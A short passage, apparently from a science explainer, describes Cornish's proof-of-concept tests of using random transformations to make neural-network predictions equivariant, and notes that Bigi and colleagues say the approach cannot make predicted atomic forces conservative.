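Cornish tested the method on four synthetic problems, such as inverting a matrix and estimating a covariance matrix from 25 random vectors. An ordinary network helped choose the transformation, and a uniformly random transformation made that choice equivariant. Across a range of matrix sizes, this method did as well as or better than every alternative. The alternatives included networks with the symmetry built into each layer, which did well on small matrices but scaled poorly. Each prediction averaged 100 random draws, which adds computation and makes the symmetry only approximate. The experiments used the random component inside a deterministic predictor, so they did not test the method on a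 generator or a stochastic simulator. Cornish describes them as a proof of concept.

This method cannot make forces conservative. Bigi and colleagues point out that conservation constrains the derivatives of the forces and does not correspond to any transformation of the input. Training can reward a symmetric Jacobian, but calculating the full Jacobian for N atoms generally takes up to 3N evaluations.
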